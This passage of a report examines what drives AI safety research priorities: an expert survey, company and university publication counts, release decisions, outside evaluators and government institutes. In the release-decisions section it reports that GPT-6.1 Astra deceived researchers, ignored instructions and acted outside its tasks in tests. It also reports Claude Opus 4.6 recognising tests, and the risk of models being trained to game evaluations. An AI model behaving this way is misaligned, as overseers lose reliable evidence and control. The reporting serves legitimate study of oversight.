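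Specialists disagreed most about the value of building AI systems that researchers can verify are safe, followed by analyzing features and circuits, a central part of interpretability, which was the most popular topic at the conferences. They were much more positive about checking interpretability methods and applying them to practical problems, an area that ranked 13th. They agreed most about detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has yet measured, which was also the area with the most raters.

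Another 29 areas, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, had too few ratings to rank, so the survey can't show that experts consider them unimportant. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research were also missing from the ranking, though such automation was one of the industry's main worries by late 2026.

The ranking gives another way to test how researchers choose topics. Experts ranked control far above robustness to small changes in inputs, but the conference count has about 33 times as many papers on robustness to hostile inputs as on control. This suggests that researchers don't simply work on whatever experts think most promising. However, the survey asked about the value of *additional* money, so a crowded topic should rank lower than a neglected one. Some of the mismatch would therefore be expected even if researchers had originally chosen well.

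### What companies study and publish

Companies' choices also influence researchers elsewhere. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

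Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies in the sample concentrated their safety research on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities focused much more on ethics and bias.

They also searched for papers on high-stakes uses and risks after deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Among all the papers on generative AI, not just the 1,178 on safety, 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578) covered any of these topics. These counts divide the credit for joint papers among the organisations involved. If companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 26 more such papers in five years.

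Dividing their counts for each topic by these totals shows where the gap lies.

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 4 | 4 |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their published research as universities did to factual and coding errors, which paying customers notice at once. Their share on misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't their customers, was about a third of the universities' share. This fits the argument that companies neglect harms to outsiders, though some of the counts are below ten.

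The low totals partly reflect the method. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for a short list of words. For medicine these were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could miss a paper on how chatbots advise patients. Companies also study deployed products without publishing the results, which Strauss and colleagues see as a large part of the problem. Companies have the records of how people use their models, but publishing evidence of harm could help someone sue them.

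Strauss and colleagues also blame concern about existential risk, which they think leads companies to treat the model itself as the danger and neglect how people use it. The paper doesn't test which cause matters more. Universities, which don't sell chatbots, also published little on persuasion and addictive features, possibly because they lack access to company data. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share usage records with approved researchers.

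The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), uses the same papers. Neither version can show whether companies changed their priorities after the incidents of 2026.

### Release decisions and outside evaluators

A company has a much stronger reason to work on a safety problem when the problem blocks the launch of a finished model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

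OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. Alignment researchers had warned about such behaviour for years before it led OpenAI to cancel the model.

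The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the company puts safety ahead of profit. An agent that lies and opens apps without permission is also a bad product, and might have led to lawsuits. A model that worked perfectly for its users but made it easier to attack other people would be a harder test of the company's priorities. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

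When tests are used this way, a company may train a model to pass them without making it safer. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often mentioned being tested, and concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic then used an interpretability method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The results indicated that the model recognised a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but suspected one in under 1% of real conversations.

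Outside evaluators had made a fairly academic question important to companies preparing to release a model. The 2026 Singapore agenda also prioritized tests that still work on such models. As a result, interpretability has become more useful to companies, whatever the experts in the 2025 survey thought of its basic research.

Evaluators gained more access later in the year. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to METR's reports but can't block them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described agreements it made in November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask for delays.

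Such access lets outsiders raise questions a company might prefer to avoid. In November METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much faster its AI research was moving. Within days, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models, so METR's criticism may not have caused the change. Companies still decide which evaluators to let in and what those evaluators can see.

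### What governments added and dropped

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

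The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new duties also included assessing foreign AI systems, including their hidden weaknesses, and resisting foreign rules that the government considers burdensome to American companies. The center later published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

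Fairness had already become a lower priority for the US government. Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its new instructions to research partners and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The emphasis on demonstrable risks may also make loss of control a lower priority, since researchers can show that a model helps with a cyberattack much more easily than that it might one day escape control.

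Britain's institute changed less than its new name suggests. It had tested models for cyber and weapons risks before 2025, and it continued to study how AI might escape human control. Its cyber tests have since become more important. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's two latest Astra models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for cyber risk.

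The institute also pays for research that has little to do with conventional security. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing power. In February 2026 the government announced the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. The Alignment Project funds work on AI control and interpretability, and tries to attract mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists who have never worked on AI safety.

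Complexity theorists, for example, study how someone with little computing power can check a claim made by someone with far more, which is similar to the problem of scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method of supervision, was the institute's chief scientist when the project began, so the choice of topics probably reflects his interests as well as government policy.

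Most of the incentives that guide researchers and companies would discourage such work. It may produce nothing publishable for years, and it won't help anyone launch a product soon. Theory also ranked low in the expert survey, though the two-year limit put slow research at a disadvantage. A government can wait longer for results than a student or a company can, which is a good reason for it to fund such work. However, the institute also tests models from some of the companies that help pay for the project.
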